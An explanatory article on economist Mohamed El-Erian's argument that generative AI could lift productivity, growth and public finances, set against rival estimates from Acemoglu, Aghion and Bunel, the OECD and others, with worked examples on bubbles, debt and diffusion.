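# Mohamed El-Erian on generative AI and productivity growth

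## Who El-Erian is and the growth problem AI is meant to solve

Mohamed El-Erian is an economist and investor who has argued since 2023 that generative AI could raise productivity and long-run growth in slow-growing, heavily indebted economies. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. El-Erian says the gain will come only if AI spreads deep into ordinary work and governments and firms contain the damage it does along the way. Other economists dispute the size of the gain and whether any of it shows in the statistics yet.

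El-Erian spent 15 years at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), rising to deputy director, and then moved into finance. From 2007 to 2014 he was chief executive and co-chief investment officer of PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers. He is now a professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania and chief economic adviser to Allianz, the German insurer that owns PIMCO, according to *Dr Mohamed El-Erian*, a profile by GIC, the Singaporean state investor he advised until March 2026. He also chairs Gramercy Funds Management, which invests in emerging markets and says his contributions include advice on how to divide money between types of asset. He therefore writes both as an economist and as someone with roles in investment firms.

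The author biography below the September 2026 column *AI's market path will get bumpier* still lists El-Erian as president of Queens' College, Cambridge. El-Erian held that post from 2020 to 2025, and Menna Rawlings took over on 1 October 2025, according to the Bennett School's *Dame Menna Rawlings*.

The Group of Thirty's *Mohamed A. El-Erian* credits El-Erian with coining the phrase "New Normal" in 2009 to describe the sluggish performance that advanced economies could expect after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2023, he began to discuss AI as a possible way out of this slow growth.

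### What productivity measures

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. An economy that produces goods and services worth 1,000 in 100 hours of work has a labour productivity of 10. If it produces 1,030 in 101 hours the next year, output has grown by 3 percent and hours by 1 percent, so labour productivity has risen by about 2 percent.

Some of that 2 percent may come from extra capital, meaning machines, buildings and software. Economists commonly give capital a weight of one third and labour two thirds. If the capital stock grew by 3 percent over the year, the extra capital explains 1 percentage point of the 3 percent growth in output, and the extra hours explain about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. Better technology and better management both raise this remainder,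 and errors in measuring output, labour or capital also affect it.

Trend growth is the rate at which an economy can grow over many years, once booms and recessions average out. If an economy grows by 3, 2.5, 0.5 and 2 percent in four successive years, its average growth is 2 percent. Over long periods, trend growth is roughly the growth in hours worked plus the growth in output per hour, or productivity. In an ageing country where hours have stopped growing, trend growth comes only from productivity.

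Much of El-Erian's case depends on two more terms. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that people use across most of the economy and that leads to further inventions. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its makers into the daily work of firms, governments and households. A technology used only by its makers and a few banks can make those firms very rich while barely raising national productivity growth.

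### The slowdown

American productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) writes in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* that it has sped up only once since then, when computers and the internet spread. Output per hour grew by roughly 3 percent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before growth slowed again.

James Manyika of Google and the Nobel laureate Michael Spence, writing in Foreign Affairs (2023), date the decline from around 2005. By their figures, US labour productivity grew by 1.73 percent a year in the decade before the financial crisis and by 0.53 percent a year in the decade before the pandemic. *AI's Promise for the Global Economy* (Spence, 2024), an article in the IMF's magazine, gives slightly different figures and splits them between the tradable and non-tradable sectors. The tradable sector produces goods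 and services that firms can sell across borders, while the non-tradable sector, which includes hospitals, builders and hotels, has to serve its customers locally.

| US productivity growth, percent a year | 1998–2007 | 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1.68 | 0.38 |
| Tradable goods and services | 4.27 | 1.23 |
| Non-tradable services | 0.73 | about 0 |

The levels differ from Frey's 3 percent, probably because the series cover different years and different parts of the economy, but the direction is clear. The gap between the two columns compounds over time. Ten years of growth at 1.68 percent would raise productivity by 18 percent, compared with 4 percent at a rate of 0.38 percent.

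Spence describes declining productivity growth as a trend across the advanced economies, not just in the United States. He adds that countries with ageing populations now produce more than three quarters of the world's output. Those countries cannot count on more workers to make up for weaker productivity growth.

### *Permacrisis*

El-Erian gives his fullest account of why this happened, and what to do about it, in *Permacrisis: A Plan to Fix a Fractured World*, published in September 2023. He wrote it with Spence and Gordon Brown, the former British prime minister, after a long series of video calls that began in the first Covid lockdown. Reid Lidow joined them later to make the three men's sections read as one.

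In *Is the world facing a state of permacrisis?*, a McKinsey Global Institute podcast with El-Erian and Spence, El-Erian describes the book's argument as an equation in which three failures explain the crises of the past fifteen years. The failures are economies' inability to grow in an inclusive and lasting way, repeated mistakes in domestic economic policy, and too little coordination between countries. He would have called the book *Changing the Equation*.

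According to the same conversation, Spence led on growth, El-Erian on economic management and Brown on the global order. So the part of *Permacrisis* on productivity and AI is mainly Spence's work, though El-Erian put his name to the whole book and has repeated that part's main argument since.

The growth argument starts from a change in what holds economies back. For three or four decades, emerging economies, China above all, added factories and workers to the world market, which kept prices down. After 2008, rich countries were short of demand as well, because households and banks were repairing their finances. Central banks could inject large amounts of money without causing inflation. Weak productivity does limited harm in these conditions because economies have idle capacity to draw on.

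Then the emerging economies' push began to fade, workforces aged, and firms started moving their supply chains to safer and more expensive places. When the pandemic ended and spending surged, supply could not keep up, and US inflation reached 9.1 percent in June 2022. When supply is the limit, pushing growth beyond what productivity allows raises prices and then interest rates. On this account, limited supply explains both the weak growth and the persistent inflation of the early 2020s, and a productivity gain appeals to all three authors because it would help with both.

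Faster growth also helps lower government debt relative to output. Spence puts that debt at 120 percent of yearly output in the United States and 88.6 percent in Europe, and interest rates on both are higher than in the 2010s. At 120 percent, one extra percentage point of growth in a year lowers the ratio by about 1.2 points, if borrowing stays the same. Slow growth leaves governments with less room for the public investment that might speed it up.

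El-Erian himself blames the failure more on finance. In the McKinsey Global Institute conversation, he says that governments ignored the supply side for about 20 years and that, among the rich countries, only Germany put serious money into infrastructure and skills. Countries competed to become financial centres instead, he says, and finance "hijacked" their growth strategies. He calls the result "20 lost years" of thinking about productivity. This is a striking admission from a former head of PIMCO, but he does not measure the effect. American finance was already expanding fast in the late 1990s, during the one productivity burst that Frey finds, so a large financial sector does not by itself stop productivity from growing.

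### What the book asks of AI

*Permacrisis* treats AI as one of several possible sources of growth. In a recording that the University of Cambridge published with the book, El-Erian names three revolutions that could raise productivity without wrecking the climate: generative AI and the technology around it, the life sciences, and the energy transition. He says all three have drawbacks but the balance is "massively in favour of the upside", and he quotes someone from the AI field who put it at 90 to 10, which is a figure of speech rather than a calculated ratio.

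In the book, AI's particular role is to raise productivity in the sectors where it has stalled. According to a passage Nathan Gardels quotes in *AI Is The Way Out Of Low Growth And Inflation*, the non-tradable sectors make up about two thirds of the US economy and nearly 80 percent of its jobs, and have been "in a productivity backwater for more than 20 years". The three argue that the best chance of changing that is "the expansion of the digital footprint" into government, health care, hospitality, retail, education and construction. If that fails, they expect a dual economy, with most people working in the part that does not advance.

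Spence's figures support this less neatly than they seem to. The non-tradable sectors have hardly any productivity growth, but they had little before 2008 either. The steep fall came in the tradable sector, from 4.27 to 1.23 percent. The tradable sector accounts for roughly two thirds of the slowdown if the two sectors are weighted by the output shares Gardels quotes, and about half if they are weighted by employment. One hope, then, is that AI might restore the fast productivity growth that factories, software and other traded industries have lost. Another is that it might raise productivity in hospitals and construction, which no earlier digital technology managed to do. The book relies more on the second hope, which involves a larger share of the economy but has much less historical support.

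Only Spence makes a detailed case for AI in this period. His August 2023 column "AI and the Productivity Imperative", which Diplomatic Courier carried, relies on an early study of customer-service agents by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Agents who worked with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. Spence treats large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, as something close to a general-purpose technology because they can handle many subjects and anyone who can write a sentence can use them.

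Spence was also the more cautious of the two about the odds. "It's not a sure thing", Spence told the Washington AI Network (2023) in November, noting that technology and finance firms had adopted earlier digital tools quickly while other sectors moved slowly or not at all. If that happens again, Spence said, inequality will worsen and there will be no economy-wide productivity surge. El-Erian later made the same worry central to his argument and called for policy to speed diffusion.

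Two reviewers doubted the plan as a whole, for different reasons. The introduction to *Permacrisis* asks readers to imagine growth that is high, durable, inclusive and green, with leaders who understand where the economy is heading and coordinate well. Steven Kamin (2024), in *Book Review—Permacrisis*, considers this impossibly ambitious. His doubt is about politics and would stand even if AI performed exactly as Spence hopes. Danny Dorling, in a review of *Permacrisis*, sees a "hypercapitalist ethos" in the remedies and expects them to entrench inequality. His objection bears directly on something El-Erian had already said about AI on television.

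### The equaliser claim

El-Erian made his earliest substantial remarks on generative AI before the book, in a CNN interview on 13 June 2023. ThinkAdvisor's *El-Erian* (2023), which reported an interview about the stock market a few weeks earlier, mentions AI only as a support for technology shares. Zahra Tayeb's *Top economist Mohamed El-Erian is excited about AI* reports the CNN remarks. He was "generally excited" about AI, more for its effect on distribution than on growth. He said that "AI is an equalizer more than it is an un-equalizer" and that it would open opportunities to lower-income groups in Western countries and, above all, to people in developing countries. He singled out education, where generative AI can adapt teaching to the student.

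In the interview, El-Erian's hope and his warning both come from AI lowering the barrier to entry. People who could never afford an expert can now get something like one. But when a barrier falls that far, he said, "people overproduce it and overconsume it", and the result can be havoc. That worry resembles what he says about finance before 2008, when easy access to other people's money let small countries build lightly regulated banking sectors several times the size of their economies, and it ended badly. He also sees a mixture of excitement and anxiety as the normal first reaction to an innovation, and recalled that the pocket calculator had made people afraid of losing their mental arithmetic.

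The customer-service study supports the claim that AI is an equaliser, since the weakest workers gained most. But it only shows a narrower gap among people who do the same job at one company, not how the gains are divided between those workers and whoever owns the AI. Gardels fears that the new wealth could go to "a plutocracy that owns the robots".

The picture is also mixed between countries. Spence expects most emerging economies, other than China and India, to be largely consumers of advanced AI in the near term. Consumers can still benefit from a technology. For example, Spence told the Washington AI Network that 85 percent of the world's people live nowhere near a dermatologist, and that an AI that screens photographs for skin cancer would tell them whether the journey to one is worth making. El-Erian therefore has a fair case on access, but his claim about income and wealth was a guess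 in 2023, and he has since put it more cautiously. His September 2026 column lists extreme inequality, low growth and high debt among the problems that AI could ease in the long run but that careless deployment could make worse in the meantime.

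## How AI would raise growth, and by how much

AI improves intelligence, which El-Erian calls "the input that goes into so much of what we do" in his September 2026 column. His case for faster growth rests on how widely that input is used. A better loom helps weavers, but better or cheaper intelligence could raise output in nearly every trade at once.

Google filmed him discussing the case with Spence and Manyika. According to *How could AI impact the global economy?*, a software-generated summary of the video, El-Erian expects AI to make existing tasks more efficient, meet unmet needs, and create abilities nobody can yet foresee.

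The gain from cheaper tasks is the easiest of these to estimate. Suppose paperwork accounts for 2 percent of all costs in an economy and AI cuts its cost by a quarter. Firms can then produce the same output with 0.5 percent less labour and capital, so total factor productivity rises by about 0.5 percent. Employers still have to find other uses for the freed workers and machines, and the saving adds nothing more to growth once every office has made it.

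Meeting unmet needs adds services where there were none, as in Spence's example of AI skin-cancer screening for people who live far from a dermatologist. But GDP counts mainly what people pay for. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assigns no value to people's use of AI at home because most of it falls outside GDP. A free AI tutor could greatly help a child without raising tax revenue that year, which matters because the argument also depends on growth to shrink public debt.

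El-Erian names the fields where he expects AI to create new abilities, but doesn't specify what those abilities will be. In a November 2025 New York Times essay, which appeared in DT Next as *AI is a bubble. Maybe that’s OK*, he expects discoveries "particularly in health and education". He also expects AI to combine with robotics, the life sciences and eventually quantum computing.

### Electricity, a new factor and a machine for inventing

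In the same essay, El-Erian writes that AI's potential "could be on par with electricity". Electricity replaced gas and oil lighting in homes and later made refrigerators and computers possible. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues, concludes that AI appears to qualify as a general-purpose technology, partly because the core technology keeps improving. The comparison is therefore reasonable as a description of the type of technology, but it doesn't show how large the gain will be.

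El-Erian's September 2026 column adds two ideas from other people. One comes from Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman, who called AI "potentially a new factor of production" in his August 2026 speech *In Our Time*. Factors of production are the basic inputs used to make goods and services, traditionally labour, capital and land. In an economy with a fixed number of workers, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because there are fewer workers per machine. Moll and Imas (2026) explain in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that a shortage of workers holds growth back less when automation lets capital do the work of labour. A country could then add to its effective workforce by building data centres.

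Warsh was more tentative. Right after the phrase, he asked whether AI would bring a significant, sustained rise in productivity, "And if so, when?" He also asked whether AI would complement workers or compete with them. El-Erian keeps the word "potentially" but leaves out these questions.

The other idea comes from Manyika, whom El-Erian reports as saying that AI is increasingly an "invention machine for inventions", helped by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Electricity could not design its own improvements. If AI can speed up research, including research on AI, it might produce a long run of gains instead of a single large one. Manyika works for a company that sells AI, but growth economists take the idea seriously, and El-Erian's boldest claim depends on it.

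### A higher level or a faster path

The boldest claim, as reported in the summary of the Google conversation, is that a big enough productivity shock could both raise output once and change the whole path of growth. The table illustrates the difference, using numbers that are not El-Erian's.

| Yearly growth | Extra output after 20 years | Lead over steady 1.5% growth after 20 years | Lead after 30 years |
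|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% throughout | 35% | – | – |
| 2.5% for ten years, then 1.5% | 49% | 10% | 10% |
| 2.5% throughout | 64% | 22% | 34% |

A ten-year boost to growth leaves the economy permanently 10 percent richer than it would have been, but growth then returns to 1.5 percent. Economists call this a level effect. If the growth rate rises permanently instead, the gap keeps widening. The two paths are identical for the first ten years, so even a decade of good growth figures could not show which one an economy was on.

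Making tasks cheaper, on its own, raises only the level of productivity, although a long series of such gains could look like faster trend growth for decades. A lasting increase in growth needs something like Manyika's invention machine. But in a model by Korinek and colleagues, a one-time increase in research effort raises the eventual stock of ideas without raising its long-run growth rate. The usual reasoning is that ideas get harder to find, so research effort must keep growing to hold the pace of discovery steady. Research also still depends on physical work, such as running trials and building equipment, which AI cannot yet take over. In all three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues study, faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030.

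They say this is probably a lower bound, because their model stops in 2030 and leaves out some of the ways automation and research could reinforce each other. If AI kept multiplying research capacity, growth could stay higher for a long time. El-Erian takes this last claim from Manyika without arguing for it himself, and it is a possibility rather than a result.

Moll and Imas suggest thinking about levels of output before growth rates, because small differences in growth compound into very large differences in output. An economy that doubles in 15 years has grown by only 4.7 percent a year. They regard 4 to 5 percent as a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than the double-digit growth that some people at AI companies predict, and they think even 4 to 5 percent would be "massive". They hold this view although they accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already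 under way. They argue that double-digit growth would also require automation across the whole economy and continued heavy spending on things machines make rather than things that still need people or scarce materials. El-Erian's argument doesn't depend on such rapid growth, since one extra percentage point a year would already matter a great deal.

### Inflation and interest rates

El-Erian argues that AI would raise what he calls the "speed limit" of economies, letting them grow faster without inflation. If AI lifts the growth of an economy's capacity from 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year, inflation-adjusted spending can also grow by 2.5 percent a year without running into shortages. *Permacrisis* describes the opposite in the early 2020s, when spending ran into limits on supply. Spence called AI "our best chance" of easing those limits.

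The logic holds, but a central bank would have trouble acting on it. Warsh told the Jackson Hole audience that the Fed directly observes only activity and has to infer supply. Raising its estimate of the economy's speed limit too early would cause inflation. Data centres also need builders, chips and power now, before most of the extra capacity from AI arrives. Warsh thought the AI buildout probably accounted for more than half of the growth in business capital expenditure in 2026, at a time when inflation was 3.7 percent.

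Interest rates could rise or fall. Lower inflation would allow central banks to cut them. Faster growth tends to push them up, because firms see more investments worth borrowing for and households that expect to be richer save less. El-Erian writes in September 2026 that heavy borrowing by the big technology firms has already helped raise borrowing costs, including mortgage rates.

### Public debt

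A government might have debt of 100 percent of GDP, pay 4 percent interest on it, and run a primary deficit (the deficit before interest) of 3 percent of GDP each year. These figures are also illustrative, not El-Erian's. If nominal GDP, which includes inflation, grows by 4 percent a year, growth offsets the interest and only the primary deficit raises the debt ratio, which reaches 130 percent after ten years. If nominal growth is 5 percent, the ratio reaches about 120 percent. If interest rates also rise to 5 percent, they cancel the benefit of faster growth and the ratio again reaches 130 percent.

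AI may do less to reduce the debt burden if it also lowers inflation. If real growth rises by a percentage point and inflation falls by the same amount, nominal GDP grows no faster than before, and the ratio of debt to GDP improves only if interest rates fall with inflation. AI would help most with debt if it raised real growth while the central bank held inflation near its target.

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) start from Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projections in which US federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent three decades later. They then add half a percentage point a year to total factor productivity growth in the business sector. GDP ends up about 16 percent higher than in the CBO projections, and debt reaches about 136 percent of GDP instead of 175.

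They find that improvement even though they assume, as the CBO does, that interest rates rise by roughly as much as productivity growth. Their primary deficit shrinks relative to GDP, whereas the simple example above holds it fixed. Of the 39 points, 30 come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Social Security, the public pension system, links existing retirees' payments to prices rather than wages, so pensioners would fall behind workers as wages rose. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would allow this, because Congress has historically kept much of its other spending roughly stable as a share of GDP. They suggest the gain "may prove at least partly illusory". If interest rates did not rise at all, debt would be another 12 points lower.

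Even a much larger boost would leave most of the projected deficit in place. Reason (2026) estimates that one additional point of productivity growth would raise an extra $834 billion a year in revenue by 2036, about a fifth of a projected $4.4 trillion deficit. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports modelling by the Budget Lab at Yale. In the most optimistic case, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment, debt levels off as a share of the economy. Job losses would worsen public finances, especially if the government paid to support people who lost work. El-Erian is therefore right that AI could give governments more room in their budgets, but they would still have to decide on taxes and spending.

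According to Dynan and colleagues, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumes far less help from AI in its forecast, only 0.1 percentage points a year of extra business-sector productivity growth over the coming decade. In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), the CBO projects that the whole economy will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

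El-Erian calls the potential payoffs "staggering" but gives few numbers of his own, so this section relies on other economists for estimates. The best-known low estimate is from Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. It is based on Hulten's theorem, which Acemoglu explained in a May 2024 column for Project Syndicate. According to the theorem, the gain in total factor productivity equals the share of tasks that AI takes over or improves, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

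Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got an estimate ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists both sets of inputs side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% |
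| Labour's share of value added in those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu's first two inputs multiply to 4.6 percent of the economy. The next two multiply to a total cost saving of 14.4 percent, and 14.4 percent of 4.6 percent is 0.66 percent. Spread over ten years, that is 0.07 percentage points a year, which would be almost impossible to see in national statistics.

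Most of the tenfold gap comes from differing estimates of the share of tasks AI could affect, which account for a factor of 3, and the share of those tasks worth automating, which account for a factor of 2.2. The saving per task accounts for the remaining factor of 1.5. This partly supports El-Erian's emphasis on diffusion, but diffusion alone would not be enough. If firms automated every task that Acemoglu thought AI could affect, and his other inputs stayed the same, the gain would be only 2.9 percent over ten years. For El-Erian to be right about the size of the gain, AI also has to be useful for more kinds of work, or save more on each, than Acemoglu assumed in 2024.

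There are good reasons to think Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity is too low. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) puts the share of labour income potentially exposed to generative AI at 40 percent, almost twice his figure. He also based his estimate of cost savings on early generative AI. In a May 2026 presentation, *Not All Is Well with AI*, he says that savings are "probably larger" now because of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

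Yet Acemoglu has hardly changed his overall estimate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports his June 2026 estimate as about 0.55 percent over the next decade, with roughly 5 percent of tasks profitably automated. That corresponds to 1 to 1.5 percent more GDP. Doubling the 2024 cost saving while leaving the share of tasks at 4.6 percent would give 1.3 percent, which is still small. But a tool that saves twice as much should also be worth using on more tasks, so it is hard to accept larger savings and keep the share near 5 percent. Acemoglu argues that most studies test AI on easy, well-defined tasks with a clear context, unlike much real work.

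### What separates the two sides

Acemoglu and El-Erian disagree most plainly about what current AI can do. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that really large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He thinks existing systems still fall short on much useful work. El-Erian wrote in November 2025 that his optimism was "based only on AI's capabilities today". His position holds only if existing systems can already do a large share of useful work and slow adoption is what holds them back.

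El-Erian and Acemoglu are closer on where the biggest gains would come from. Acemoglu expects more from AI that lets workers do tasks they could not do before than from AI that does old tasks more cheaply. His example is AI that helps electricians diagnose and solve problems. This resembles the unmet needs and new abilities in El-Erian's account, and the 2024 formula includes neither. Acemoglu complains that technology companies are mostly building tools to replace labour, so the gains from new tasks may not arrive without a change of direction.

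The formula also leaves out research. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Acemoglu for dismissing this channel in a single sentence, and argues that even a modest shift towards research that relies on heavy computing could double productivity growth. But the small research effect that Korinek and colleagues find suggests that including research would not change Acemoglu's estimate much by 2030, and the disagreement matters more for the decades after that.

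Most other estimates fall between the extremes. The OECD expects AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to total factor productivity growth, and Aghion and Bunel's full range is 0.68 to 1.3 points, according to Tom Cunningham's *forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). Korinek and colleagues' scenarios vary much more, from 1.6 to 32 percent more GDP by 2030.

If capital has a weight of one third and eventually grows in step with output, each point of total factor productivity growth adds about 1.5 points to output growth. The one extra point of growth in the illustrations above therefore requires about 0.67 points of total factor productivity growth a year. That is almost exactly Aghion and Bunel's lower figure, slightly above the top of the OECD's range and nearly ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The gain El-Erian needs is therefore within the range of economists' forecasts. However, all three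 estimates cover about ten years, so they can support a decade of faster growth but not a permanent increase in the growth rate.

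## What must happen first: investment, adoption and control of side effects

In a CNBC interview on 26 October 2026, El-Erian said AI needs three things before it can produce broad productivity gains: frontier innovation (building more capable models), wider adoption and effective control of the risks. He said only the first was going well, according to EconoTimes' *El-Erian Says AI Companies Face a Sharper Test as Market Matures* (2026).

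By El-Erian's account, investment, adoption and control of side effects are not equally urgent. In an earlier interview, One Decision's *Will AI Upend The Global Economy?* (2025), he said that productivity would still improve widely if innovation stopped and people got adoption right. Frontier progress matters more for the lasting rise in growth that Manyika's invention machine might bring.

### The rational bubble

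Investors are spending so much on that progress that El-Erian, borrowing a phrase from Spence, calls it a "rational bubble". In the November 2025 essay that DT Next reprinted, he argues that it makes sense to risk losing everything on several bets if a few could return a thousandfold. An investor who puts $1 million into each of 100 AI firms and loses it all on 99 still ends up with $1 billion, ten times the outlay, if the last one returns a thousandfold. The investor would break even with just one such winner in every 1,000 bets.

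This works only for people who buy early and at a low price. A company already worth $1 trillion cannot grow a thousandfold, because it would then be worth more than all the household wealth in the world. The argument fits venture capital much better than the stock market, though El-Erian applies it to both. He also says two biases push investors on. They think falling behind is far worse than overspending, and they fear missing out. Both biases would keep them spending even if the expected return were poor, which makes the bubble look less rational.

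El-Erian expects three forces to burst the AI bubble. The cost of engineers, data centres and energy keeps rising. Google and Microsoft can pay from their other businesses, but weaker rivals must rely on debt or on circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund each other. Some firms put an AI label on ordinary services to attract money, as firms once added ".com" to their names. Outside events such as new regulation, misuse, a break in the international supply chain or too few customers could also cut off revenue.

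The economy could gain from AI even if investors lose heavily. If competition among model makers drives prices down, most of the benefit goes to the businesses that use AI rather than the shareholders who funded it. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Top economist Mohamed El-Erian warns the AI bubble will ‘end in tears’* that El-Erian also expects credit losses, but compares them to cockroaches, which are unpleasant and come in groups, rather than termites, which eat away at the structure. By October 2026, El-Erian was pleased that investors had begun to separate strong AI companies from weak ones.

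El-Erian has weaker evidence that the spending is paying off. In his September 2026 column, he writes that the revenue growth of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, validates the size of the industry's capital expenditure. But most of Nvidia's revenue comes from that capital expenditure, so it shows only that technology companies are buying chips. How much those companies' customers spend on AI would be a better test of whether the chips earn back their cost.

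### How a rational boom can collapse

El-Erian told CNBC in October 2025 that he was "not too worried" about an AI-driven boom, according to ThinkAdvisor (2025). *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, by the MIT economist Caballero (2026), gives a reason to worry more. It models a boom in which high share prices make sense only while investors keep believing in them.

In the model, AI does workers' tasks, so adding capital doesn't cause a labour shortage, and the return on capital stays flat for a while instead of falling. Income shifts towards the owners of capital, who save a larger share as they get richer. Their saving lowers the return that investors demand, which supports high share prices. The economy can then settle with either little capital and no AI or a great deal of both.

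The economy can move from the low state to the high one only if investors are optimistic. Caballero writes the growth rate of capital as ψ ln *q* − δ, where *q* is the market value of capital divided by its replacement cost, δ is the share that wears out each year, and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to prices. With illustrative values of 0.5 for ψ and 0.1 for δ, which are not Caballero's, capital grows by about 10 percent a year when *q* is 1.5. If investors lose confidence and *q* drops to 1.1, capital shrinks by about 5 percent a year. The fall in investment then confirms their pessimism, and the economy returns to the low state.

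Caballero and El-Erian mean different things by a rational boom. El-Erian means a portfolio with many losers and a few enormous winners, whose innovations survive the crash. Caballero means a shared belief that pays off only if people hold it for long enough, and a crash undoes the build-up of capital. He presents this as a possibility, not as proof that the current boom works that way. His model holds technology fixed, so it leaves out the discoveries El-Erian relies on. A trained AI model still works after its maker goes bankrupt, but chips wear out and someone has to pay to replace them. A crash would probably slow frontier innovation more than the use of existing AI models.

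Customers could prevent the crash by spending enough on AI to justify the investment. In a 2025 column, Spence writes that whether there is an AI investment bubble will depend largely on how AI spreads, and how fast, over the next few years.

### Working "on" AI and working "with" it

El-Erian distinguishes working "on" AI (building it) from working "with" it (using it in ordinary jobs). He told One Decision that society is "so in love" with the builders that it neglects what users need. A village clinic or school in Africa, for example, needs electricity and an internet connection before an AI adviser or tutor can help.

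El-Erian says the United States leads in building AI, but China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are ahead in using it. He credits the UAE with a policy of getting AI to every citizen and complains that the United States has no comprehensive diffusion policy. In a January 2026 column, he warned that this gap would determine who dominates the next phase of productivity growth (El-Erian, 2026).

According to Spence, the Chinese government has asked the large technology platforms to develop or enable uses of AI in particular sectors, such as health care, logistics and self-driving vehicles, and it encourages them to release open-source models that smaller firms can adapt. China installed 54 percent of the world's new robots in 2024, while producing a little over 30 percent of the world's manufactured goods. This is good evidence that its factories are automating quickly, but little evidence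 about whether Chinese offices and hospitals use generative AI more than American ones do.

El-Erian also complains that employers treat AI as a way to cut costs when they should use it to make their workers better. Suppose ten employees make 100 units a day and AI lets each make 12.5 instead of 10. The firm can make the same 100 units with eight people, or keep all ten and make 125 if it can sell them. Output per worker at the firm rises by a quarter either way, but if the firm cuts staff, the economy can gain much less unless the two people who leave find work that is just as productive. Acemoglu makes much the same complaint about the companies that build AI tools.

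### "Broad but shallow"

El-Erian writes in September 2026 that diffusion has been very broad but rather shallow, and credits a Google study that he doesn't name. His description fits a July 2026 study, which *Understanding the AI economy* (Iscenko and Strand, 2026) summarises in almost the same words. Manyika and Google DeepMind's Alex Imas helped write the July study, and both later wrote an essay with El-Erian.

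The full study in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) used about 14.65 million interactions with Google's AI tools from two weeks in April 2026. Software removed identifying details, separated work from other uses, grouped similar conversations and matched the groups to official US lists of occupations and the tasks in each. The study counted an occupation as using AI if at least 50 people worldwide had used the tools for it, and a task if at least 25 had.

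| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Occupations with AI use | 68% |
| Share of US employment in those occupations | 88% |
| Tasks with AI use, in the median occupation that had any | 21% |
| Occupations with AI use in at least half their tasks | 11% |
| Occupations with AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks | 3% |

A task counts toward the 21 percent if at least 25 users anywhere in the world have used AI for it, even if millions of others in the same job have never tried it. The figure is therefore not the share of tasks for which the average worker uses AI, as Axios' *Google* (2026) reports, and it could greatly overstate how deeply a typical worker uses AI. It could also be too low, because the data leave out other companies' tools and paid business use of Google's models through its programming interface. Much of the heaviest automation is likely to happen in those excluded uses,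 so the finding that users try to automate a whole task in fewer than 10 percent of conversations about non-routine mental work doesn't refute El-Erian's complaint about cost-cutting employers.

Surveys also suggest that many people use AI at work but few use it often. Half of American employees used it at work in early 2026, up from 21 percent in 2023, but only 13 percent used it every day, according to Gallup figures in Tom's Hardware (2026). In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, 44 percent worked for organisations that were scaling AI across the enterprise, and 37 percent reported a positive effect on earnings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Urges Slower Frontier AI as Adoption Outpaces Earnings Gains* (2026).

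### Would firms adopt AI without a plan?

The Gallup figures also count against El-Erian's call for a diffusion policy. The share of American workers using AI more than doubled in under three years without such a policy. AI investment was already broad across industries, according to a survey of 734 senior financial executives published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, and the executives expected it to expand rapidly in 2026. Competition gives firms a reason to do more, since companies that don't invest in training risk losing ground to rivals already getting results, as Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, told Fortune (2026).

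Many employers have ignored that incentive so far. In a Google survey reported by Allwork.Space (2026), only 14 percent of workers said their employer had offered them AI training in the previous year. Redesigning how work gets done is also harder than buying software. MIT Sloan's *AI and jobs* (2026) reports that Curto Millet expects the biggest gains to come from such redesign rather than from adding AI to existing routines.

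Spence's case for government help is more specific than El-Erian's. He expects technology, finance and professional services to adopt AI without help, because they have the money and knowledge to experiment. Health care and construction lag behind, and he doubts that private firms can fix the causes, which include scattered data, missing skills, regulation and businesses too small to bear the cost. A single hospital, for example, cannot make every other hospital keep records in a compatible format. Spence wants the government to guide adoption sector by sector, as it already guides private innovation in defence. Without that guidance, he expects AI to spread quickly in some sectors and slowly in others, much as in the dual economy that *Permacrisis* describes.

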